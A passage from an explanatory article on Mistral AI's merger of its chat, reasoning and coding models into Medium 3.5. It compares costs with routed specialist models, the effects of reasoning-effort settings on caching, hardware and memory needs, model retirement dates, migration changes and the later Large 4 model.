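| Reasoning | 1,000 | 400 | 4,000 |

Mistral recommends "high" reasoning effort for coding with Medium 3.5, so this estimate includes a reasoning trace. Slightly more than half of the model's output in Artificial Analysis' tests was reasoning, so 2,000 reasoning tokens for a 2,000-token answer is realistic. A coding request then costs 6 cents on Medium 3.5 (3 cents for input and 3 cents for output), compared with 1.2 cents on Devstral 2.

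For the router, the company could use the small classifier in Mistral AI's *Pricing*, which customers train on their own categories and which costs $0.10 per million tokens. If it reads 1,000 tokens of each request, it adds 10 cents per thousand requests. Suppose it sends one request in ten to the wrong model, and each mistake wastes as much as an average request costs. A thousand requests then cost:

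| Per 1,000 requests | Router and specialists | Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 700 chat | $0.84 | $3.15 ("none") |
| 200 coding | $2.40 | $12.00 ("high") |
| 100 reasoning | $2.40 | $3.45 ("high") |
| Running the router | $0.10 | – |
| Routing mistakes | $0.56 | – |
| **Total** | **$6.30** | **$18.60** |

Medium 3.5 costs about three times as much as the router and specialists. Not needing a router saves only 66 cents here. The two totals would be equal only if the router wasted a full Magistral answer, at 2.4 cents, on more than half of all requests. Turning reasoning off for coding would lower Medium 3.5's total to $15.60, still far more than the specialist setup.

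Effort mistakes cost more than routing mistakes in this example. Each chat request that runs on "high" by mistake adds a 4,000-token trace, which costs 3 cents. A hundred of these mistakes add $3.00, over five times the cost of the router's hundred mistakes. A company that leaves everything on "high" pays $39.60, more than double the careful company's bill.

This doesn't show that merging is expensive in itself. Small 4, also a merged model, is priced at $0.15 and $0.60 per million tokens. The same thousand requests would cost $1.63 on it, about a quarter as much as on the specialists. Medium 3.5 costs more to use because Mistral charges more per token, probably partly because the model's dense design needs more computation for each one.

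Medium 3.5 is also a better model than the ones it replaced, and a customer may care more about the cost per finished task than per request. It completed 33% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench Hard, compared with 19% for Devstral 2. With coding requests five times as expensive, as in the example, each completed task would still cost nearly three times as much. The higher price is easier to justify for tasks that Devstral 2 can't do at all, since retrying them on the cheaper model wouldn't help.

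Customers who had been sending everything to Magistral, including easy questions, can save a lot. In the example, a request costs 2.4 cents on Magistral, 3.45 cents on Medium 3.5 with "high", and 0.45 cents with "none". These customers save money if at least 35% of their requests can run on "none". This assumes that Magistral writes a full trace for every question. If it needed only 1,000 thinking tokens for an easy question, the share would have to be 70%.

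These prices affect developers who pay by the token. Vibe users pay a fixed monthly fee or nothing, so higher model prices can affect them only through tighter usage limits or a later fee increase. Mistral halves its API prices for batch work, which customers submit in bulk and don't need immediately. Medium 3.5 then costs $0.75 and $3.75, still almost twice the ordinary price of Medium 3.1.

### Changing model or effort in mid-conversation

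The cost model treats each request as separate, but chats and coding sessions resend a growing history with every turn. To avoid reprocessing all of it, providers keep a prefix cache, which stores the computation for the start of a prompt. Mistral AI's *Prompt caching* lists the price of cached tokens as 10% of the normal input price. Mistral caches tokens in blocks of 64 and doesn't guarantee that a cached copy will be available.

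A model can reuse this computation only if the prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, because the stored values for each token depend on all the tokens before it. They also depend on the model's weights, so a different model can't use them. When a router moves a conversation from a chat model to a coding model, the coding model has to process the whole history.

A merged model avoids this, but most of the saving disappears when the effort changes. The effort setting appears to sit between the tool descriptions and the first message, so changing it from "none" to "high" makes the stored computation for every message useless, even though the messages haven't changed.

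Consider a history of 40,000 tokens, of which the system prompt and tools take up 3,000. At Medium 3.5's price, processing it for the next turn costs:

| What happens before the next turn | Tokens from the cache | Cost of the history |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 40,000 | $0.006 |
| The effort changes | 2,944 | $0.056 |
| The conversation arrives from another model | 0 | $0.060 |

Changing the effort is therefore almost as bad for the cache as changing the model, and a switch meant to save money can cost more than it saves. For example, a developer might switch from "high" to "none" for one easy turn. This avoids a 4,000-token trace that would have cost 3 cents, but adds 5 cents in lost caching. At these prices, switching for a single turn stops being worthwhile once the messages exceed about 22,000 tokens. Switching back may be cheaper if the provider still has the earlier "high" version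 stored.

Cache misses add the most cost for coding agents, which make a new request at every step. Over 50 steps with a 40,000-token history, the input costs about $0.30 if the cache works every time and $3.00 if it never does. A router that picked a new model at each step would bring the cost close to $3.00. It could instead use one model for the whole session, but it would have to predict the session's needs from the first message. A merged model suits sessions that move between questions, debugging and calculations, provided the developer keeps the same effort setting throughout.

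### Sharing machines

Specialists need their own machines, and some of them will be idle while others are busy. Suppose that chat, coding and reasoning each need 10 copies of a model on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the provider wants enough copies to cover demand two standard deviations above average. Three separate groups need 16 copies each, or 48 in total. If the demands vary independently, a shared group needs:

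$$30+2\sqrt{3^2+3^2+3^2}\approx 40.4$$

That rounds up to 41 copies, about 15% fewer. If all three kinds of work peak at ten in the morning, the saving disappears. Sharing can also delay chat users' short replies, because they run on the same machines as reasoning traces that can take half a minute to write.

A small company that runs its own models can gain much more, because it has to run at least one whole copy of each. Mistral AI says Medium 3.5 can run on as few as four GPUs. Medium 3 and Devstral 2 also need at least four each, and Magistral Medium, which Mistral trained from Medium 3, presumably needs the same. Three specialists would take at least twelve GPUs, even if each gets only a few requests an hour.

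An office with a few dozen employees might never use all of that capacity. In a published test by vLLM, a single AMD MI300X chip running Medium 3.5 generated 438 tokens per second across up to 32 simultaneous requests. The requests in the cost example produce 1,520 output tokens on average, so one chip could handle roughly 1,000 an hour. Real capacity would be lower because the test used prompts of only 1,024 tokens.

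### When merging saves memory and when it doesn't

It seems obvious that one model should take up less memory than three, but that depends on their sizes. At one byte per parameter, a billion parameters take up one gigabyte:

| Models in memory | Parameters | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Small 3.2, Magistral Small 1.2 and Devstral Small 2 | 3 × 24 billion | About 72 GB |
| Small 4 | 119 billion | About 119 GB |
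| Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | About 128 GB |
| Three specialists as large as Devstral 2 | 3 × 123 billion | About 369 GB |

Small 4 takes up 65% more memory than the three small specialists together. All of its experts have to be in memory because any token may use any of them. The download is larger still, at 242 GB according to Willison, because Mistral published the weights at about two bytes per parameter. The three specialists would take up 144 GB at that precision, so the ratio is about the same.

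The specialists also don't have to be in memory together. A programmer with a 32-gigabyte computer can load Devstral Small 2, then close it and load Magistral Small for a math problem. Small 4 doesn't fit on that computer at one byte per parameter.

Among larger models, merging probably does save memory. The last row of the table is hypothetical because Mistral never disclosed the sizes of Medium 3.1 and Magistral Medium. But Medium 3.5 has only about 5 billion more parameters than Devstral 2, so using it to replace Devstral 2 and any other model larger than about 5 billion parameters reduces the total.

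Besides the model's weights, the machine has to keep intermediate results in memory for every conversation in progress, and these can take up a lot of space. A single MI300X can hold Medium 3.5's weights, but vLLM recommends halving the context window to 131,072 tokens on that GPU because the full length fails even without images. With three specialists, each model needs its own spare memory for conversations, and if they run on different machines, a busy coding model can't use the memory the chat model leaves free.

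### Testing, fine-tuning and faults

Replacing three specialists with one model does not necessarily reduce the number of tests. The merged model has to do the same three jobs at two effort settings, which makes six combinations to test instead of three, and a change meant to improve one can make another worse. The company no longer has to test a router, though, or trace the errors it causes. Those errors are hard to trace because a bad answer may mean that the model is weak or that the router sent the request to the wrong model.

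Fine-tuning involves a similar trade-off. A law firm that wants its assistant to write in the house style can train one merged model and get that style in every task. The firm must then check that the training hasn't made the model worse at code or changed how it behaves on "high". With separate models, it could train the chat model and leave the coding model unchanged. If the chat model has 24 billion parameters, training it also costs much less than training a model with 128 billion.

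Merging the models also changes how many jobs a single fault affects. Suppose each model is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. With three specialists, at least one is down about 3% of the time, but all three are down together only a millionth of the time. A merged model is down only 1% of the time, but chat, coding and reasoning then all fail at once. If the three jobs have equal traffic, the average share of failed requests is the same in both cases. A company that can tolerate a broken coding tool but not a complete outage is better off with the specialists. A router weakens this advantage because every request depends on it, as OpenAI's users experienced when its router failed.

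A fault in the model files can also affect many kinds of work. The wrong entry in Medium 3.5's first settings file affected long inputs of every kind, from contracts to codebases. If such an error had been in Devstral 2 alone, people who downloaded a chat model wouldn't have noticed.

Even a successful update to a merged model affects chat, coding and reasoning at once. Some of Mistral's model names are aliases ending in "latest" that point to whichever version the company currently recommends, so an application that uses one can change its behavior overnight. Aalborg University recommends naming a dated version when results have to be reproducible. That works until Mistral retires the version, when a company using a merged model has to retest its chat, coding and reasoning applications in the same weeks.

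### When specialists and a router still win

Specialists are hard to beat at narrow work in large volumes. When a programmer pauses while typing, an editor may ask a model to complete the line, perhaps sending 2,000 tokens and getting 50 back. Mistral still sells Codestral for this, at $0.30 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens. A thousand completions cost about $0.65 on Codestral and $3.38 on Medium 3.5. The programmer wants each completion immediately, which leaves no time for reasoning. These requests are all completions, so the editor can send them straight to Codestral without a router.

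The same holds wherever the application already makes the type of task clear. If all of a company's coding requests come from one tool and all its chat requests come from another, the company can assign a model to each tool with a fixed rule that is almost never wrong. A merged model would mainly add convenience there, and it was expensive at Medium 3.5's launch prices.

Limited hardware also favors small specialists, as the memory example shows, and so does a need for stability. A hospital that has spent months testing a model for one purpose may want to keep that exact version while it updates the others.

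A company can also route between merged models. In the cost example, it could send the 700 chat requests to Small 4 and keep Medium 3.5 for coding and reasoning. A thousand requests would then cost $15.82, including the router, instead of $18.60. The saving is only 15% because coding accounts for most of the bill. If Small 4 could also handle half of the coding requests, the total would fall to about $10.40. The company would have to test this on its own code, since Small 4 is the weaker model and a failed repair can waste programmer time worth far more than the 5 cents saved.

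## Which models did Mistral retire, and which specialists did it keep?

Mistral scheduled the last Magistral and Devstral models for removal from its API on 31 July 2026, and Medium 3.1 for 31 August. It kept separate models for completing code, handling speech and scanning documents, and continued to release new specialist models after the merger. In October, it deprecated Medium 3.5 too, in favor of Mistral Large 4.

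### The retirement timetable

Once Mistral retires a deprecated model, requests to it fail with a 404 error, according to Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*. The dates below are all in 2026 and come from ChangeRadar's 15 June copy of Mistral's table.

| Model | Deprecated | Planned retirement | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | 27 February | 31 March | Devstral 2 |
| Devstral Small 1.1 | 27 February | 31 May | Small 4 |
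| Devstral Medium 1.0 | 27 February | 31 May | Medium 3.5 |
| Magistral Small 1.2 | 30 April | 31 July | Small 4 |
| Magistral Medium 1.2 | 22 May | 31 July | Medium 3.5 |
| Devstral 2 | 22 May | 31 July | Medium 3.5 |
| Medium 3 and Medium 3.1 | 22 May | 31 August | Medium 3.5 |

Mistral AI confirms the deprecation dates and replacements for Magistral Medium 1.2 and Medium 3.1 on their model pages. The retirement dates, and both dates for Devstral 2, come from ChangeRadar's copy. By November, Mistral's *Models Overview* listed every model in the table under "Deprecated & retired", a heading that doesn't distinguish the two stages.

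Two of the replacements hadn't been released when Mistral deprecated the older Devstral models in February. Small 4 came out 17 days later and Medium 3.5 two months later, so Mistral must have added or changed those entries afterwards.

Customers who used Devstral Small 2 had the most trouble. Mistral released it in December and later directed them to Devstral 2, a model five times the size. Customers who switched by the end of March had to switch again by the end of July.

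Under a lifecycle policy in place by August, Mistral promises six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and one month for a preview or experimental one. Devstral Small 2, which was experimental, got 32 days' notice. Magistral Medium 1.2 and Devstral 2 got 70 days, and Medium 3.1 got 101. The six-month promise may be newer than these deprecations. If it had applied, the last three models would have stayed available until 22 November.

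Mistral AI also left the May deprecations out of its changelog, although it recorded several others there in September. A developer who followed only the changelog might have learned of the July deadline only when error messages appeared.

### What happens to the weights

When Mistral retires a model from its API, it stops running the model for customers but usually leaves the files online. People who have already downloaded the model keep their copies. Mistral planned to retire Mistral 7B, its first model, from the API on 30 March 2025. Almost 20 months later, ChangeRadar still found versions of the model's weights among Mistral's downloads.

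Mistral had published the weights for Devstral 2 and all the retired Small models, but not for the retired Medium models. Some customers ran Medium 3 on their own machines by arrangement with Mistral, and the end of the API doesn't by itself switch off those copies.

Devstral 2's weights are published, but its licence allowed large companies to use the model only through Mistral's servers or under a commercial licence. Now that the API version is gone, they need the commercial licence. Anyone who keeps running an old model also has to supply the hardware and deal with faults in the surrounding software.

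Mistral's Pierre Stock told Journal du Net that open weights protect customers because a model is much harder to cut off once copies exist all over the internet. He was talking about Large 4, but the argument also applies to retired models. Magistral Medium's users did not have this protection because its weights were not open.

### What customers had to change in their code

The changes a customer had to make depended on which model they were leaving. The table covers customers who wanted the new model to do the same job as the old one.

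| | From Medium 3.1 | From Magistral Medium 1.2 | From Devstral 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model name | `mistral-medium-2508` | `magistral-medium-2509` | `devstral-2512` |
| New model name | `mistral-medium-3-5` | `mistral-medium-3-5` | `mistral-medium-3-5` |
| Reasoning setting | `reasoning_effort` "none" | Replace `prompt_mode` with `reasoning_effort` "high" | `reasoning_effort` "high" |
| Response to expect | Plain string | List with a trace and an answer | List with a trace and an answer |
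| Recommended temperature | 0 to 0.7 | 0.7, as before | 0.7 instead of 0.2 |

Magistral users who changed only the model name would probably have gotten worse answers to hard questions, because Medium 3.5 answers directly by default. Their programs would have kept running without an error message.

A leftover `prompt_mode` could also cause requests to fail, because Mistral AI has rejected requests with unsupported parameters since January 2024. Deleting the old setting is safer than leaving it in place. Programs that use Mistral's Agents or Conversations services have to put `reasoning_effort` inside `completion_args`, according to Mistral AI. In May, after the merger, Mistral's documentation page *Adjustable* still listed only the Small line as supporting `reasoning_effort`.

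Devstral's users had the most to change. Their programs had received plain text and now had to separate the answer from the reasoning trace, keep the traces in the conversation history, and raise their output limits. Magistral's users had always received traces, but those who wanted to set reasoning to "none" for easy questions needed code that could also accept a plain string.

Customers who used an alias such as `mistral-medium-latest` didn't need to change the name, but Mistral warns that an alias's price and behavior can change without notice. The alias `mistral-medium-3` can also switch models, because it points to the newest 3.x version. Only a name with both numbers, such as `mistral-medium-3-5`, always refers to the same model.

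IINTS's *Mistral Model Migration*, one outside software project's notes, shows how small the basic change could be. For its smaller cloud model, the project switched to `mistral-small-latest` and set `reasoning_effort` to "high". Its default was already a Ministral 3 model running on the user's own computer, which keeps working when Mistral retires models on its servers.

### The specialists that stayed separate

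Mistral kept some specialist models separate from Medium 3.5. A June version of Mistral's *Models Overview* listed models for code completion, speech, document scanning and moderation under "Specialist". This table shows the best known, along with Leanstral, which Mistral offered as an experiment.

| Line | Job | What it produces | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | Completing code as a programmer types | A short piece of code | July 2025 |
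| Voxtral | Speech | Text from audio, or audio from text | Voxtral 3, October 2026 |
| OCR | Reading scanned documents | Text with its position on the page | OCR 4.1, July 2026 |
| Leanstral | Formal proofs | Proofs in the language Lean 4 | Leanstral 1.5, summer 2026 |

Codestral has changed the least. By November, Mistral had deprecated or retired the May 2024 and January 2025 versions, but not the July 2025 version, which has now outlasted every Magistral and Devstral model.

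Voxtral and OCR have both had major updates since the merger. On 20 October, Mistral AI released four Voxtral 3 models, three that turn speech into text and one that turns text into speech. The newer OCR models divide each page into blocks, label them as titles, tables, equations and so on, and can give a confidence score for each block or word. A company that scans invoices can use the scores to decide which invoices a person should check.

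Mistral also entered new fields. According to its blog, in July it announced Robostral Navigate, an 8-billion-parameter model that steers robots using a single camera, and in August Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model that screens text and images for unsafe content. By November, it had added Timestral, which forecasts how a series of numbers will continue. The largest Timestral has 209 million parameters, about one six-hundredth as many as Medium 3.5.

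Leanstral's status is less clear. Mistral released it in March and updated it to version 1.5 around the start of July. But Mistral planned to retire the first version on 30 June and version 1.5 on 30 September, and named no replacement for either. Mistral's *Leanstral*, a governance page, lists both versions as "Active", but the page may be out of date. Leanstral therefore remained a separate model after the merger, but customers apparently can no longer buy it as a service.

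The governance page also lists Small 4 as Leanstral's base model. Mistral built this specialist from a merged model, the reverse of its usual order.

### Why chat, reasoning and agentic coding were easier to merge

Mistral has not published a rule for deciding which models to merge, but the models it kept separate suggest that the choice depends more on how a model is used than on the subject it covers.

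In chat, reasoning and agentic coding alike, a model receives text, sometimes with images, and writes more text, such as a reply, a proof sketch or a command to run a test. The tasks differ mainly in how long the model should think and which tools it should use. They also share many skills, as the Magistral experiments showed.

Most of the specialists Mistral kept handle a different kind of input or output from Medium 3.5, or have to be small or fast. Voxtral works with sound, Timestral with series of numbers, and Robostral Navigate with camera images and movement. Codestral must finish a line before the programmer has typed it, and a safety filter may have to check every message that a service handles. A 128-billion-parameter model could do much of this latter work, but it would be too slow or too expensive.

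The OCR models fit this pattern only partly, because Medium 3.5 can also read a photographed page, and a developer could ask it to return the text in a fixed layout. Mistral's OCR service provides positions and confidence scores in a form that other software can rely on. It differs from Medium 3.5 more in convenience and reliability than in basic ability.

Models that take a different kind of input can also be merged into the main line eventually. Mistral once had a separate line for images, Pixtral, and it deprecated Pixtral Large in February with Medium 3.5 as the eventual replacement. Voxtral Small already accepts spoken instructions and answers them in text, so Mistral could presumably build audio into its main models as well. For now, its Voice Agents service, which came out with Voxtral 3, uses separate models to transcribe a caller's speech, generate a text reply and speak it.

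Leanstral doesn't fit the pattern. Writing a proof in Lean combines reasoning with agentic coding, since the model writes a step, runs the checker and reads the errors. A merged model should therefore be able to do this work, which may be why Mistral let the separate service end, though Mistral has not said so.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Like Medium 3.5, Large 4, which Mistral nicknamed "Le Chonk", combines following instructions, reasoning and agentic work in one model, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. Journal du Net reported on the day of the preview that Large 4 would become the default in all of Mistral's products within weeks, after user tests, and that the other models would remain available.

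Unlike Medium 3.5, Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, with about 1 trillion parameters. For each token it uses four of its 128 experts and one more that handles every token, as the German-language news site news.at reported from the model card. That comes to about 52 billion active parameters, although Mistral gave 49 billion in its announcement. Large 4 therefore does less than half as much computation per token as Medium 3.5, but it needs far more memory. The examples on its model card all use eight GPUs, while Medium 3.5 can run on four.

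The reasoning setting changed more than the basic idea of a merged model did. Mistral AI describes these differences, apart from the default for the older models, which comes from their chat template:

| | Small 4 and Medium 3.5 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted values | "none", "high" | "low", "medium", "high" |
| If the request leaves the setting out | "none" | "high" |
| Least reasoning available | A direct answer | A trace, with "low" effort |
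| Response format | String or list | List |

The preview accepted "none", but the released version always reasons. A developer who built on "none" in early October had to switch to "low" a few weeks later and accept a longer wait and more output. Mistral's policy allows such changes during a preview.

Leaving out the reasoning setting can also give unexpected results, because Medium 3.5 answers directly by default while Large 4 uses full reasoning. Mistral's software libraries may not reject a value that the chosen model doesn't support, because they accept every value used by any model on the platform. For example, GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, takes "low", "high" and "max".

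Mistral's documentation gives no reason for dropping "none", so any explanation is a guess. One possible reason is that a model that always reasons doesn't have to learn two opposite behaviors, which caused problems for Alibaba's first hybrid models. Another is that most of the work Mistral advertises for Large 4, such as long coding and research tasks, benefits from reasoning.

Large 4 is a merged model that can chat, but unlike Medium 3.1, it can't reply without a thinking trace, which is an important gap. Small 4 is the only one of Mistral's current merged models that can.

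Large 4 always reasons, but it can still cost less than Medium 3.5. CloudPrice, a price tracker, lists Large 4 at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, compared with $1.50 and $7.50 for Medium 3.5. For a chat message with 1,000 input tokens and a 400-token answer, Large 4 would cost less than Medium 3.5 with reasoning set to "none" if Large 4's reasoning trace stayed under about 1,400 tokens, though the user would still have to wait for the trace.

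Since Mistral no longer has a Devstral line, its customers depend on Large 4 for difficult coding. Mistral says professional reviewers scored the Large 4 preview's code at 3.74 out of 5 in a blind comparison it commissioned from the data company Surge AI. Claude Opus 5 got 4.22, and three Chinese models got between 3.40 and 3.60. Journal du Net was less impressed by the preview's results on DeepSWE, a test of agentic software development, where the preview trailed GPT-6 Astra and two open-weight Chinese models. Mistral was still training the model at that point.

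Mistral may also build more specialists from Large 4, which it calls the foundation for a new generation of specialised models. That would repeat on a larger scale what it did with Small 4 and Leanstral. According to news.at, selected partners, including Orange Cyberdefense, already have access to a variant specialised for security work.

### Medium 3.5 in December 2026

Medium 3.5 is now deprecated. Mistral lists it among its deprecated and retired models, and its page for the model gives 31 October as the deprecation date and Large 4 as the replacement. CloudPrice also marks it "Deprecating", though this is weak evidence on its own, since the tracker shows Medium 3 as "Available" months after its planned retirement. ChangeRadar's table still lists Medium 3.5 as "Active" because that part of the tracker dates from June.

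Mistral deprecated Medium 3.5 six months after releasing it, compared with nine months for Medium 3.1, eight for Magistral Medium 1.2 and five and a half for Devstral 2. Merging the lines therefore did not give customers a longer-lived model. A company that moved from Devstral 2 to Medium 3.5 at the July deadline had three months before Mistral told it to plan another move.

Mistral gives no retirement date for Medium 3.5 in its overview. Its lifecycle policy uses the model's name as an example of a generally available model, which would mean six months' notice and retirement around 30 April 2027. If Medium 3.5 never left the preview stage in which it launched, Mistral needed to give only one month's notice and could have retired it from 30 November. Customers who still depend on it can check the date with Mistral.

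Users have no newer Medium model to move to. In November, Mistral's list of current general models included Large 4, Small 4 and three small Ministral models, plus three models from Z.ai and DeepSeek, two of which Mistral describes as optimised for coding and agentic work. Companies can also still use Medium 3.5's weights if they can run them and their revenue is low enough for the licence.
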